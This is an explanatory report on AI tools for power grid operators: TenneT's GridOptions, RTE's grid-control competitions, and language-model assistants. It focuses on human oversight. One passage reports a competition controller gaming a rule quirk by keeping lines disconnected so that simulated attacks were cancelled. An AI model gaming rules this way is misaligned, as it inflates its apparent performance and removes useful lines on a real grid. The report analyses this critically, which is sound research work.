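Opening the coupler removes the overload without reducing output, but each park then depends on a single line. GridOptions would reject this plan because the tool requires at least two branches (lines or transformers) on each busbar of a split substation and excludes arrangements in which one failure would cut off part of the grid. Realistic plans split larger substations, where both halves keep several connections.

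### From forecast to a set of plans

Operators use GridOptions in the security analysis that begins the evening before the day in question. They can wait about an hour for results. The first version covers nine substations, and a plan specifies how to arrange them at each time step of the next day. Viebahn and colleagues describe a process with seven steps:

1. The program loads TenneT's operational grid model and the forecasts of generation and demand for the next day.
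2. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement and time step, both with all equipment in service and after single failures. It uses the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that ignores losses and voltage differences. No arrangement may have more than three open couplers.
3. A filter keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many consecutive hours, and makes sure that each hour has enough of them.
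4. A search links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest.
5. The program groups the plans by the substations they switch and selects a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
6. The commercial simulator that TenneT uses in its operations recalculates the selected plans with a full alternating-current (AC) model.
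7. A dashboard displays the results.

The cost in step 4 combines five objectives: low loading with all equipment in service, low loading after a failure, few moments when switching occurs, few open couplers, and little switching between one arrangement and the next. The program repeats the search with many random sets of weights because operators may value these objectives differently. It also adds plans that keep one arrangement all day.

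None of these steps requires a neural network, so an engineer can trace why a plan scored well more easily than with a learned policy. There are still far too many possible plans for anyone to check by hand. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to speed up later versions.

The operator can use the dashboard to compare each plan with the default, in which all couplers stay closed. A table shows the highest loading for each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, with yellow and red warnings. The operator can also open the detailed results for each possible failure and a drawing of the switches in each substation. The dashboard marks equipment that operators cannot switch remotely.

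GridOptions' role ends once it shows its proposed plans on the dashboard. Operators decide whether to adopt a plan and, after coordinating with any staff on site, carry out the switching themselves. GridOptions is therefore a review-only agent, an AI system that can analyze and recommend but has no technical means of changing the grid.

TenneT simplified the process for its first deployment because running every step each day took too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have given operators too much to understand. It ran the search offline on historical days and evaluated new plans with the operators before adding them to a fixed shortlist, which it might update once a month. Only the AC calculation and the display ran for each new day. Operators could study an unusual arrangement well before they needed it, and in the evening they only had to decide whether it suited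 the next day's forecast. However, the shortlist may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

### Performance

Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in every hour but one. They also report a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider, without giving figures for it. They do not report how often operators adopt a plan or how much redispatch the tool has avoided.

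The comparison with operators' own plans matters because operators already use switching. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* used real planning data to estimate what switching could add to redispatch. In its example results, optimized switching reduced the optimization's objective value by up to 50.7 percent, but existing German day-ahead practice already achieved about 70 percent of that reduction. On those figures, a better tool could add about 15 percentage points. The Dutch figure may be quite different, but measuring any such tool against no switching would overstate its benefit.

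The plans' quality also depends on what the search misses. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, using one highly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. Every hour had at least 19,590 possible arrangements, so there were more than 10^100 possible plans for the day. They found an exact method that avoids checking every plan individually. It groups consecutive hours with the same arrangement into blocks, and limits how many couplers may be open and how often the arrangement may change.

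The method looks for plans on the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Once the flows for each arrangement were available, the search took less than three minutes. It found about 164 million such plans, but these had only 83 different combinations of scores. Some kept the N-1 loading below 100 percent with a single change of arrangement during the day. One reached about 80 percent with five changes and up to three open couplers.

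Groeneveld and colleagues then gave 30 minutes to an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters plans and keeps the better ones, to search the same data. Its best configuration found 9 of the 83 combinations, and no configuration found a plan without overloads. An operator who saw only those results could reasonably have decided that switching was not enough, and then paid for redispatch.

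The test covered a single day with fixed forecasts and the DC approximation, and it did not evaluate GridOptions, which searches differently. But GridOptions also relies on filters and sampled weights, so it could miss useful plans too. TenneT could use the exact method to measure how many useful plans GridOptions misses, if any.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether operators can use GridOptions. All eight senior operators who were using the tool at the time worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four had no difficulty, and the others finished with some help or after asking questions. The average success score was 90 out of 100, while the score for trust in AI tools was a more moderate 69.2. Three operators also rated usability and workload very favorably, but the team had chosen two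 of them for their excellent performance on the tasks.

In the recorded sessions, the three operators first examined the default plan and identified the overloaded hours and equipment, and only then added the proposed plans to the table. This order is helpful because they diagnosed the problem before they saw a solution. They sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew the switching. The evaluation did not include poor plans, so it shows that operators can navigate the tool but not that they would notice a bad recommendation.

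### What operators check before they act

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Stef Koster's Delft master's thesis (2025), describes how TenneT's operators check information in practice. Koster observed eight operators during two half-shifts, the equivalent of one working day, in a control room for the 110-kV and 150-kV grid. Koster also spoke with four of them, two senior and two regular, asking them to explain their reasoning when the work allowed. The study is exploratory, and TenneT did not permit photographs or recordings.

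One incident shows how much checking an operator may do. The loading of a branch rose to 110 percent, although the forecast showed no congestion there. When it reached 120 percent, the operator devised two ways to reroute the power and tested both with contingency studies in the control system, but neither was good enough. The operator then tested isolating a section of the grid. This relieved the overload but gave up N-1 security, and the operator accepted it as a temporary solution. For a lasting solution, the operator arranged redispatch with two producers to remove a 50 MW surplus.

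The operator found the cause only afterwards, by comparing the declared schedule with live measurements and checking other systems. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

Before acting, the operators Koster observed wanted to know whether the forecast still matched the measurements and why the problem had arisen. They also wanted to test their own ideas on the current state of the grid. Depending on the case, they checked maintenance schedules, the weather and electricity prices, since a change in prices might make producers reduce output without any intervention. The forecasts did not explain the expected congestion and came only every one to three hours. Operators had to gather the evidence from separate tools, which took time while the grid remained at risk.

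Other projects have studied why operators might reject a plan. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators grid arrangements, asked whether they would implement them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for optimization programs. The German project *InnOpTEM* found that operators would still have to check optimized plans extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and flows pushed into lower-voltage grids, any of which can make a plan unacceptable even if its loading figures are excellent.

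Turning operators' objections into constraints is useful because the program can then stop proposing plans they would reject. But an objection that was sound last year may be outdated after a substation upgrade, and operators will not see the plans that the constraint removes. Someone therefore needs to review the constraints as well as the plans.

Koster and colleagues used the control-room sessions to design closer cooperation between operators and GridOptions. They start from the observation that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, while the time to decide shrinks. Their design has a different pattern for each period:

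- A day ahead, the operator requests plans for two differing forecasts and tests each plan against the other forecast.
- During the day, the operator fixes the substation settings that look effective and asks the program to optimize the rest. The program repeats the calculation as forecasts change and alerts the operator when the plan no longer works.
- After an unexpected failure, the operator limits the search to one area and less than five minutes.

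Koster and colleagues illustrate these patterns with one prototype interface, which shows forecast congestion, saved plans and the operator's requests on a timeline extending 48 hours ahead. The paper reports no user test of the prototype, though the thesis adds expert feedback on the design. The patterns are sensible, particularly the test against a second forecast, but there is no evidence yet that they help operators make better decisions.

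### Three modes of cooperation

GridOptions serves as an example in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, which covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic. The 2025 paper distinguishes three modes of cooperation:

- **AI-assisted full human control:** The AI collects and combines information and may propose decisions. A person carries out every action.
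- **Joint human-AI decision-making:** Both the person and the AI can observe, decide and act. They need two-way communication so that each knows what the other is doing, and they can learn from each other.
- **Full AI-based control:** The AI performs self-contained functions without approval, and the operator coordinates them. If something fails, people must be able to return to a less automated mode and intervene in detail.

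GridOptions belongs to the first mode because information flows only from the tool to the operator, who makes the final decision and implements it. Before GridOptions, operators also had to come up with remedial actions themselves. The paper recommends introducing AI support gradually, so that operators can learn to work with it and build trust. TenneT should consider the more advanced modes only after GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

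"Full human control" accurately describes who acts, but it gives little indication of how much the tool influences the decision. The term covers both an operator who adopts the top plan every evening without checking it and one who tests each plan on live data. GridOptions reduces an enormous number of plans to 20 or 30 and leaves only the final choice to a person, so it partly crosses Onnasch and colleagues' boundary between analyzing information and selecting an action.

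The paper argues that showing operators evidence for and against several options makes them less likely to rely on the AI too much or too little. This follows an approach called evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. The benefit is plausible, since comparing plans requires more thought than accepting or rejecting one. But it has not been established for GridOptions, because the user evaluation did not measure reliance.

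### Can operators meaningfully review the plans?

GridOptions meets causal power best of the four conditions for effective oversight. The tool can't switch anything, and operators can reject all its plans. They can choose an alternative, such as their own plan or redispatch, and deciding in the evening leaves hours to arrange it. Alternatives are harder to arrange if operators discover a problem only when the switching is due, because redispatch requires lengthy communication with producers.

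Operators' epistemic access is weaker. The AC simulator checks the DC approximation, but it uses the same forecast and grid model. Suppose both calculations predict that a plan will put about 90 MW on a line with a limit of 100 MW. If an undeclared solar park then produces 70 MW, and 30 percent of it flows over that line, the actual flow is 90 + 21 = 111 MW. The facility in Koster's incident, which had a declared output of 0 MW, would have caused this kind of error.

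| Error | Can the AC calculation reveal it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The DC calculation underestimates a flow | Usually | Contingency study in the control system |
| The DC calculation overestimates a flow and excludes a good plan | No, because the plan never reaches it | Wider offline search; the operator's own plan |
| The forecast omits generation | No | Live measurements; a second forecast |
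| The grid model includes a line that is out of service | No | Breaker positions; maintenance schedule |

Showing more plans does not help with the last two errors, since all the plans share them. An operator may even gain confidence from seeing 25 plans that show congestion in the same places, though they do so because they all use the same forecast.

Viebahn and colleagues call day-ahead data "usually flawed" and suggest, as one extension, testing plans again on real-time data with the control system's own power-flow program. Operators can already run such studies by hand, as they did during Koster's visit, and TenneT could require one before each planned switching action, early enough to arrange redispatch if the plan fails. Under the conceptual framework, the tool should also measure the uncertainty of its results, which would help operators decide which plans to check again.

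Operators can also see little of what the program has left out. Its search can miss a reasonable compromise even when every calculation is correct. Suppose three plans have the following scores, and the program adds a penalty of 3 points per switching action to the peak loading.

| Illustrative plan | Peak loading | Switching actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6 | 80 + 18 = 98 |
| B | 91% | 4 | 91 + 12 = 103 |
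| C | 100% | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

Plan B has a lower loading than C and needs less switching than A, so an operator might well prefer it. But no choice of weights gives it the lowest weighted total. A has the lowest total when each switching action adds less than about 3.3 points, and C does when each adds more. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights, but it then has to discard most of the plans it finds.

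The designers have partly addressed this problem too. The selection deliberately includes plans that use different substations, and operators help evaluate new plans for the shortlist. The conceptual framework proposes letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. This would be particularly useful because operators could then challenge the selection itself. TenneT could also keep the discarded plans in a searchable list, so that an operator could find, for example, every plan that leaves a certain substation unchanged.

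The remaining conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend more on the control room than on the software. The evening analysis is calmer than an emergency, and operators are responsible for the result, which gives them a reason to check it. But a shortlist that works for months may encourage automation bias, especially if the same plan usually comes out best. TenneT could test for this in a training simulator by including a plan that looks good in the forecast but overloads a line according to the live measurements. The test would measure how many operators find the overload before ordering the switching, and whether they still have time to use another plan.

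## Research agents that act on the grid and call the operator when unsure

TenneT's GridOptions leaves every switching action to the operator. RTE, the French transmission grid company, has led research on agents that choose and carry out actions themselves and call the operator when they predict that they will fail. The operator would no longer review every action, but would have to take over at short notice when the agent can't solve a problem. So far, these agents have acted only on simulated grids.

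### RTE's proposal for an assistant

RTE's first proposal was more modest. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes "hypervision", a single interface that shows tasks instead of separate alarms. The task for an overloaded line would include its priority, the time left, related events and possible actions with their expected effects. Operators could reorder the tasks or add their own. The assistant would also flag when it is uncertain and give the reason, such as a poor weather forecast.

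In one example from the proposal, forecasts at 7:00 show possible incidents in two areas. The first might happen at 9:00, and the operator could still correct it afterwards in three ways. The second might happen at 8:30, but its only remedy is preventive and has to start within a couple of minutes. The operator must either act on a forecast that may be wrong or give up the remedy. An assistant can show how uncertain the forecast is, but it can't remove that dilemma.

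Operators still make the decisions in this design. Marot, Rozier and colleagues nevertheless worry that persuasive recommendations could erode operators' expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. They want operators to keep solving problems by hand. They also note that no standard way to test such an assistant existed. RTE's competitions test agents, but not an operator and an assistant working together.

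### The simulated task

RTE launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions in 2019. Participants submit an agent that has to keep a synthetic grid running, typically for a week of simulated time. TU Delft, which held an edition in 2023, says each step represents five minutes because human operators work with five-minute snapshots.

At each step, the agent observes the flow on every line, the generation and consumption at every node, and how long each disconnected line has been out. In the Delft edition, this came to more than 4,000 values. The agent sees the complete and correct state of the grid, so it never faces a problem like the one in 2003, when MISO's grid model still included a line that had tripped.

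The agent can cheaply disconnect or reconnect lines and rearrange the connections in a substation. It can also change the output of power stations or curtail (reduce) wind and solar output, which costs money. There are more than 70,000 possible switching actions. In the 2021 edition, an agent could rearrange only one substation per step and could not act on the same equipment twice within 15 minutes (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). It could simulate an action on the current grid before taking it, but it could not see future demand or failures.

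A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically. A program called the opponent also disconnects lines. In 2021, it did so about once a day, for two to eight hours at a time, and disconnected heavily loaded lines more often. The simulation ends early if any substation loses part of its supply.

These rules suit overloads that develop over minutes but don't cover faster events such as the 2025 Iberian blackout, in which the final voltage rise and collapse took less than one time step.

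### Warnings under an attention budget

The 2021 edition had about 100 participants and added a way for the agent to warn an operator that the agent might fail. Each warning had to name one of three areas of the grid. Warnings made up 30 percent of the total score and operating costs the other 70 percent. The warnings did not affect the simulated grid, and no person received them, because the operator was represented only by a number called the attention budget.

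Each warning uses 1 unit of the agent's budget. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than 1 unit cannot send a warning. An agent that has used its whole budget must therefore wait 16 hours before it can send another.

A warning counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. With less time, an operator could not study the problem, and the organizers considered earlier warnings too unselective. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. For a valid warning, the score is

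warning score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − lead time) / 25)²] × area factor

where the lead time is in minutes and the area factor is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. The competition paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit only with the square. A week without a failure scores 100, and a failure without a valid warning scores −200.

In the following example, three agents each have a budget of 2 at 06:00 and fail at 18:00.

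| Illustrative agent | Warnings sent | Budget just before 17:30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns too often | 06:00 and 10:00 | 0.7 | −200 |
| Warns too late | 17:55 | 2.7 | −200 |
| Warns usefully | 17:30 | 2.7 | 96, or 64 for the wrong area |

The first agent may also detect the danger at 17:30, but it has too little budget left to report it. This limit is acceptable in a competition, where it stops agents from warning all the time. It would be dangerous in a control room, because an agent would be most likely to use up its budget during a storm, when the operator most needs its warnings. A grid company could use such a budget to hold back minor warnings, but it should let severe ones through.

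### Results of the 2021 competition

The two best agents kept the grid running in the same number of weeks, but the winner gave better warnings.

| | Winner (xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Warning score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
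| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to warn | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the best ones. It warned the operator only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more directly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes an alarm strategy that combined rules with a neural network. The network estimated how appropriate a warning was, and the agent could warn when the estimate exceeded 70 percent.

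The individual scores show that the agents were poor at locating the problem. Only one of the nine valid warnings has a score that fits the right area, while guessing randomly among three areas would get three right on average. Nine warnings are too few to conclude that the agents did worse than guessing, but nothing suggests they did better.

Most warnings also did not precede a failure. If the winner's daily rate covers all the time it ran, about 132 simulated days, it sent around 83 warnings and correctly warned of five failures, or about 17 warnings per failure. The other warnings were not necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have narrowly avoided a failure, but they would still have interrupted the operator.

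The winner missed three failures because its last warning came only 10 minutes beforehand. Such late warnings often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, when the agent failed too soon afterward to give earlier notice. In another week, the runner-up sent its last warning 75 minutes before it failed and then had no budget left for another. Marot, Donnot and colleagues conclude that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough".

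### Later competitions

In the 2023 edition, an agent had to raise an alert when it might not be able to handle a line failure in the next hour. This is more reasonable than asking it to predict its own failure, because the agent cannot know when the opponent will attack, but it can simulate the loss of each line in turn, as contingency analysis does.

Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) is the winning company's own account. Its agent scored 61.13 for alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The published totals are consistent with weights of 60 percent for operation, 15 percent for the use of renewable energy and 25 percent for alerts. Without the alert score, Artelys would have come second. Learning to give good alerts is difficult partly because feedback is rare. In Grid2Op, the software used in the competitions, the alert reward is zero except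 after an attack or a blackout.

The score in the 2026 edition gives 80 percent of the weight to operation and 20 percent to the use of renewable energy, with no term for warnings. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, which completed 189 of 208 test weeks and scored 64.39. The controller uses optimization and short simulations instead of a learned decision rule. It made 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, which leaves most of a five-minute step for a person to examine its choice.

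This entry also exploited a quirk in the rules. The opponent cancels an attack if one of the lines it could attack in that region is already disconnected, so the controller kept one such line in each region out of service. In a local test over 764 weeks, turning this tactic off raised the number of attacks from 62 to 2,378 but reduced completed weeks only from 706 to 679, so most of the controller's success did not depend on the quirk. On a real grid, the tactic would remove a useful line without preventing a storm from damaging others.

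The 2021 winner completed 67 percent of weeks and this entry completed 91 percent, but the grids and attack rules differ, so the increase is only a rough sign of progress. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulations by dividing control among several agents, since control of real grids is often decentralized.

### From simulation toward the control room

AI4REALNET, a European project with a budget of about €4 million, runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. In *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) describes the project's open-source software for grids. The software combines agents, a component that predicts when an agent will fail, and an interface called InteractiveAI, which displays the grid, notifies operators of risks and offers suggestions they can adopt.

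As of February 2026, the project planned to integrate these components on a virtual machine at RTE in April. This test installation would not give an agent control of the French grid. GridOptions has reached a control room, but it can only propose plans.

None of these publications reports a test in which a grid operator received an agent's warning and took over, so the competitions provide evidence about when agents warn but not about whether operators can use the warnings. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) also finds few real-world examples of people and AI systems that learn from each other.

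Marot (2022), in slides on RTE's work, did not expect grid companies to deploy such agents autonomously or operators to trust them. The aim is an assistant that communicates with operators and leaves them in control. Such an assistant would propose an action and add a warning when its confidence is low, so the operator would already be following its work when the warning came. An agent that acts alone until it gets into trouble requires much more from the operator.

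### Does the agent know when it is unsure?

An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the actions to which it assigns 90 percent confidence succeed. Agents in the 2021 competition gave only a warning or no warning, so the competition could not measure calibration directly. It measured whether warnings preceded failures, which matters more to an operator.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues found that a better agent's failures can be harder to predict. They tested a simple rule that raised a warning when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert agent that tried to correct problems, because it used up its warning budget on problems that agent could solve. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised the numbers to 21 and 13. A capable agent fails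 for more complicated reasons than an agent that does nothing, whose failures are simple and easy to predict.

A separate program could monitor the agent instead. Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, grouped simulated failures into five types and trained models to predict them. The best model distinguished survival from failure in 87 percent of cases. Because failures are rare in normal operation, most of such a model's alarms could still be false. If a model were right 87 percent of the time for both safe and failing periods, and 10 of 1,000 periods ended in failure, it would catch about 9 failures and raise about 129 false alarms.

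Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried a harder task, training models to predict which of several possible actions would let the grid survive a failure over the next 3 to 17 hours. The models ranked an action that led to survival above one that did not in only 57 to 61 percent of comparisons, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Models they did not try may do better.

Their work also suggests that warnings should cover more than overloaded lines. The controller sometimes failed because it could no longer find a feasible change in generation. Before those failures, power stations had less room to reduce their output (a median of 79 MW, compared with 151 MW at the end of completed weeks), but line loading was no higher. A warning rule based only on overloads could miss these cases.

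Unfamiliar conditions are the most serious problem, because an agent's estimate of its own reliability depends on the conditions it was trained or tested on. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a program disturbed the values an agent observed on a small 14-bus grid. With random disturbances, the agent survived about 95 percent as long as it did without them. Against another program that had learned which disturbances did the most harm, it scored below 30 percent on all three robustness measures. Ordinary tests can therefore miss serious weaknesses in an agent.

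Artelys also tested its 2023 agent on a more realistic simulator. Its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. The agent still ran the grid fairly well in the new conditions, but the score leaves out alerts, so the test did not show whether the agent still alerted the operator when it was likely to fail.

A grid company can rely less on the agent's self-assessment by enforcing limits on its actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions in rare conditions. It proposes a safety shield, a form of bounded autonomy, that enforces limits while the agent is running. The shield can block an action that breaks a known limit even if the agent is confident, but it can't find a solution when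 all the permitted actions fail.

### Can the operator take over in time?

The 35-minute ideal is the organizers' choice and does not come from measurements of operators. Whether it is long enough depends partly on the remedy. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose the grid will fail at 18:00 and changing a power station's output takes 15 minutes, so the operator has to decide by 17:45. A warning at 17:25 leaves 20 minutes to understand the problem and choose an action, while a warning at 17:40 leaves 5. The competition's rules allow both. The National Research Council estimates 15 to 30 minutes for an unfamiliar situation, so the earlier warning is probably sufficient, but the later one leaves little room for error.

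An operator may also have to take over an unfamiliar grid. Before one of its failures, the 2021 runner-up made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal arrangement. An operator who had not followed these changes would have to work out both what the agent had done and what had gone wrong. The competition's area label, meant to help with this, was usually wrong.

Taking over after every warning could make failures more likely. If only about one in ten of the winning agent's warnings were followed by a failure, an operator who always took over would have to succeed more than nine times in ten to improve on leaving the agent in control. Before taking over, operators would need to judge whether the warning was right. For that they would need the agent's recent actions, the actions it had considered and a contingency analysis that does not depend on the agent.

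The researchers argue mainly that warnings save operators' attention for difficult moments. Marot, Donnot and colleagues add that constant supervision may be physiologically impossible. Their winning agent took 23.5 actions a week, or about 3.4 a day, and sent 0.63 warnings a day. An operator who responded only to warnings would be interrupted about 80 percent less often than one who approved every action, but at 4 minutes per approval would save only about 11 minutes a day. The simulated grid covered only one-third of a 118-bus test system. The argument is stronger for a national grid, where an agent might act hundreds of times a day.

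Bainbridge's objection applies here, since operators would receive only the hardest cases and have the least practice. Better agents would make this worse by calling operators less often. The competition paper acknowledges that operators may lose touch with the grid and not know what or where the problem is when they have to intervene. It responds with an earlier and more specific warning, which helps with missing information but does not restore lost skill.

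Grid companies could also give operators some of the routine problems, in line with RTE's 2020 call for manual problem-solving. If operators handled one in five of the winning agent's actions themselves, they would get about 0.7 problems a day to practice on. They would be interrupted about twice as often as with warnings alone, but still far less often than if they approved every action. Grid companies could use a training simulator to test whether this is enough practice. Operators could take over from an agent 15, 35 or 60 minutes before a failure, with some false warnings included, and the company could compare how often they keep power flowing to customers with how often the agent would have done so alone.

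## Language-model assistants that summarize data for operators

Unlike the agents in RTE's competitions, which choose switching actions, language-model assistants mostly produce text, such as a summary of alarms, an answer about an operating procedure, or an explanation of which line failure would do the most harm. They use a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next.

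Operators have good reason to want these summaries. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, expects control-room data to keep growing while the number of operators stays about the same. Kelly's ideal alarm system would combine alarms, planned outages and market notices into a short description of what is abnormal, its likely cause and similar past events. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour. At 5 seconds per alarm, an operator would need 83 minutes just to read an hour's worth. It is therefore fairer to compare an assistant's summary with the part of the alarm list that an operator could get through alone than with the whole list.

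### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model has no built-in information about the grid's condition tonight, so other software has to supply it. For documents, this software usually relies on retrieval. It splits operating procedures and past outage records into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the operator's question and compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, often with the formula

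similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The highest-scoring passages go to the language model with the question. If the software passes on five passages and an important exception to a procedure ranks sixth, the model has to answer without it.

These assistants usually get measurements from a database. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026) describes an assistant for local grids with batteries. Its language model only translates the operator's question into a database query. Other software checks that the query is valid and read-only, and fixed rules compare the results with limits on voltage, power and battery charge.

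When a question requires a calculation, such as a power-flow study with one line out of service, the language model writes a structured command that names a program and its inputs. Conventional software runs the calculation and returns the numbers. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE connected its simulation software to language models in this way. The connection uses a server that offers 34 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI to other software.

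A contingency analysis of a large grid can return more results than a language model can process at once, so RTE's server combines results or filters out limit violations that it classifies as non-binding. The model can still request the details, but its summary may lack a result because the server filtered it out beforehand.

The model then writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It can therefore fabricate, or "hallucinate", information, because a plausible number can be a likely continuation even if no source contains it. A sentence with an invented number can read as smoothly as one with a correct number.

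### Four projects in late 2026

Four US projects range from a tool in daily use to one without published results.

| Project | Status | Data | Output | Can it change the grid? | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, by OATI at CAISO | In production | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | Nightly reports, alerts, answers | Reviewers make the decisions | Processing time |
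| eGridGPT and its alarm tool, by NLR | Demonstrated | Alarms, instructions, forecasts, simulations | Explanations and suggested steps | Unclear; the operator confirms steps | No accuracy figures |
| GridMind, by Argonne | Research prototype | Models of test grids | Calculated results with explanations | Only in a simulation | Success rate and speed |
| PNNL's work with Amazon | In development | Grid data and test scenarios | Planned decision support | Not specified | None yet |

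The software vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI) makes Genie. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid in most of California and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Its Genie pilot became public in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie is now in production. The performance figures come from a CAISO presentation on a panel that OATI convened in 2026.

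Companies that want to take a line or power station out of service send CAISO an outage request. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation and 200 for transmission every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. If that time covers only the new requests, each gets less than 3.5 minutes on average.

Genie divides this work among several programs, or agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the pilot, in which one agent looked for keywords in requests and their free-form notes, while others searched for similar past outages or compiled reports. The production version also answers questions about procedures, with citations, and sends alerts about critical outages. Every night, it analyzes more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anomalies for the reviewers.

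However, eight minutes is the software's running time, not the time reviewers save. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that total review time would be CAISO's first measure of success and that CAISO was still establishing a baseline. Khuhro doesn't report how long reviews take with Genie or give a rate of errors or missed problems. OATI's *AI for grid operators* claims that CAISO's operators streamlined workflows "from weeks to minutes", but doesn't identify the workflows.

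According to Khuhro, reviewers have final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. OATI's product page also lists an "Autonomy Agent" and advertises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy", which is confusing because an operator in the loop has to approve each action. The permissions on Genie's connections to other systems would show whether it can act more clearly than these labels do.

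Outage review is a good place to start because Genie finishes its report before the reviewers begin work, which gives them time to check it. The main risk is that they stop looking closely at unflagged requests. CAISO could measure this by fully reviewing a random sample of those requests. If reviewers found no missed problems in a sample of 300, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to tests of a learned policy.

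The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), is developing eGridGPT to speed up decisions. *Digital Twin + AI*, by Choi, Jain and Zhang, combines a language model with a digital twin, a grid simulation that uses real-time measurements. The simulation can test a proposed action before the operator takes it. A related tool, SEA-IT, applies generative AI to SCADA alarms.

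In Kroposki's example, an operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations after an unfamiliar event. The assistant reports that many substations have stopped sending measurements, lines are overloading, and frequency is falling. For each problem, it proposes a step that the operator can accept or decline: restarting the data link, rerunning the power-flow calculation, or changing generation through automatic generation control.

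In the example, if many substations have stopped sending data, the reported overloads might come from outdated or missing measurements, so the operator should resolve the data problem before trusting the other findings. The operator also accepts either proposed step with the same "Y", even though repeating a calculation does not affect the grid and changing generation does. Requiring extra confirmation for changes to the grid would make accidental approval less likely.

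In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) describes SEA-IT as a tool that runs on a local AI model and is funded by the US Department of Energy. Choi acknowledges several obstacles: power flows follow physical laws rather than likely outcomes, extreme events may be missing from the training data, and confidentiality agreements restrict access to real data. The presentation gives no accuracy figures for the tool.

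*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that connects language models to programs for contingency analysis and optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest generation within the grid's limits. A user can ask it to increase the load at one location and solve the problem again, but only on standard test grids with 14 to 300 buses. All the language models tested solved the optimal power flow on a 118-bus grid in every run. This is a modest test because the model only has to call the right program, and the program does the mathematics.

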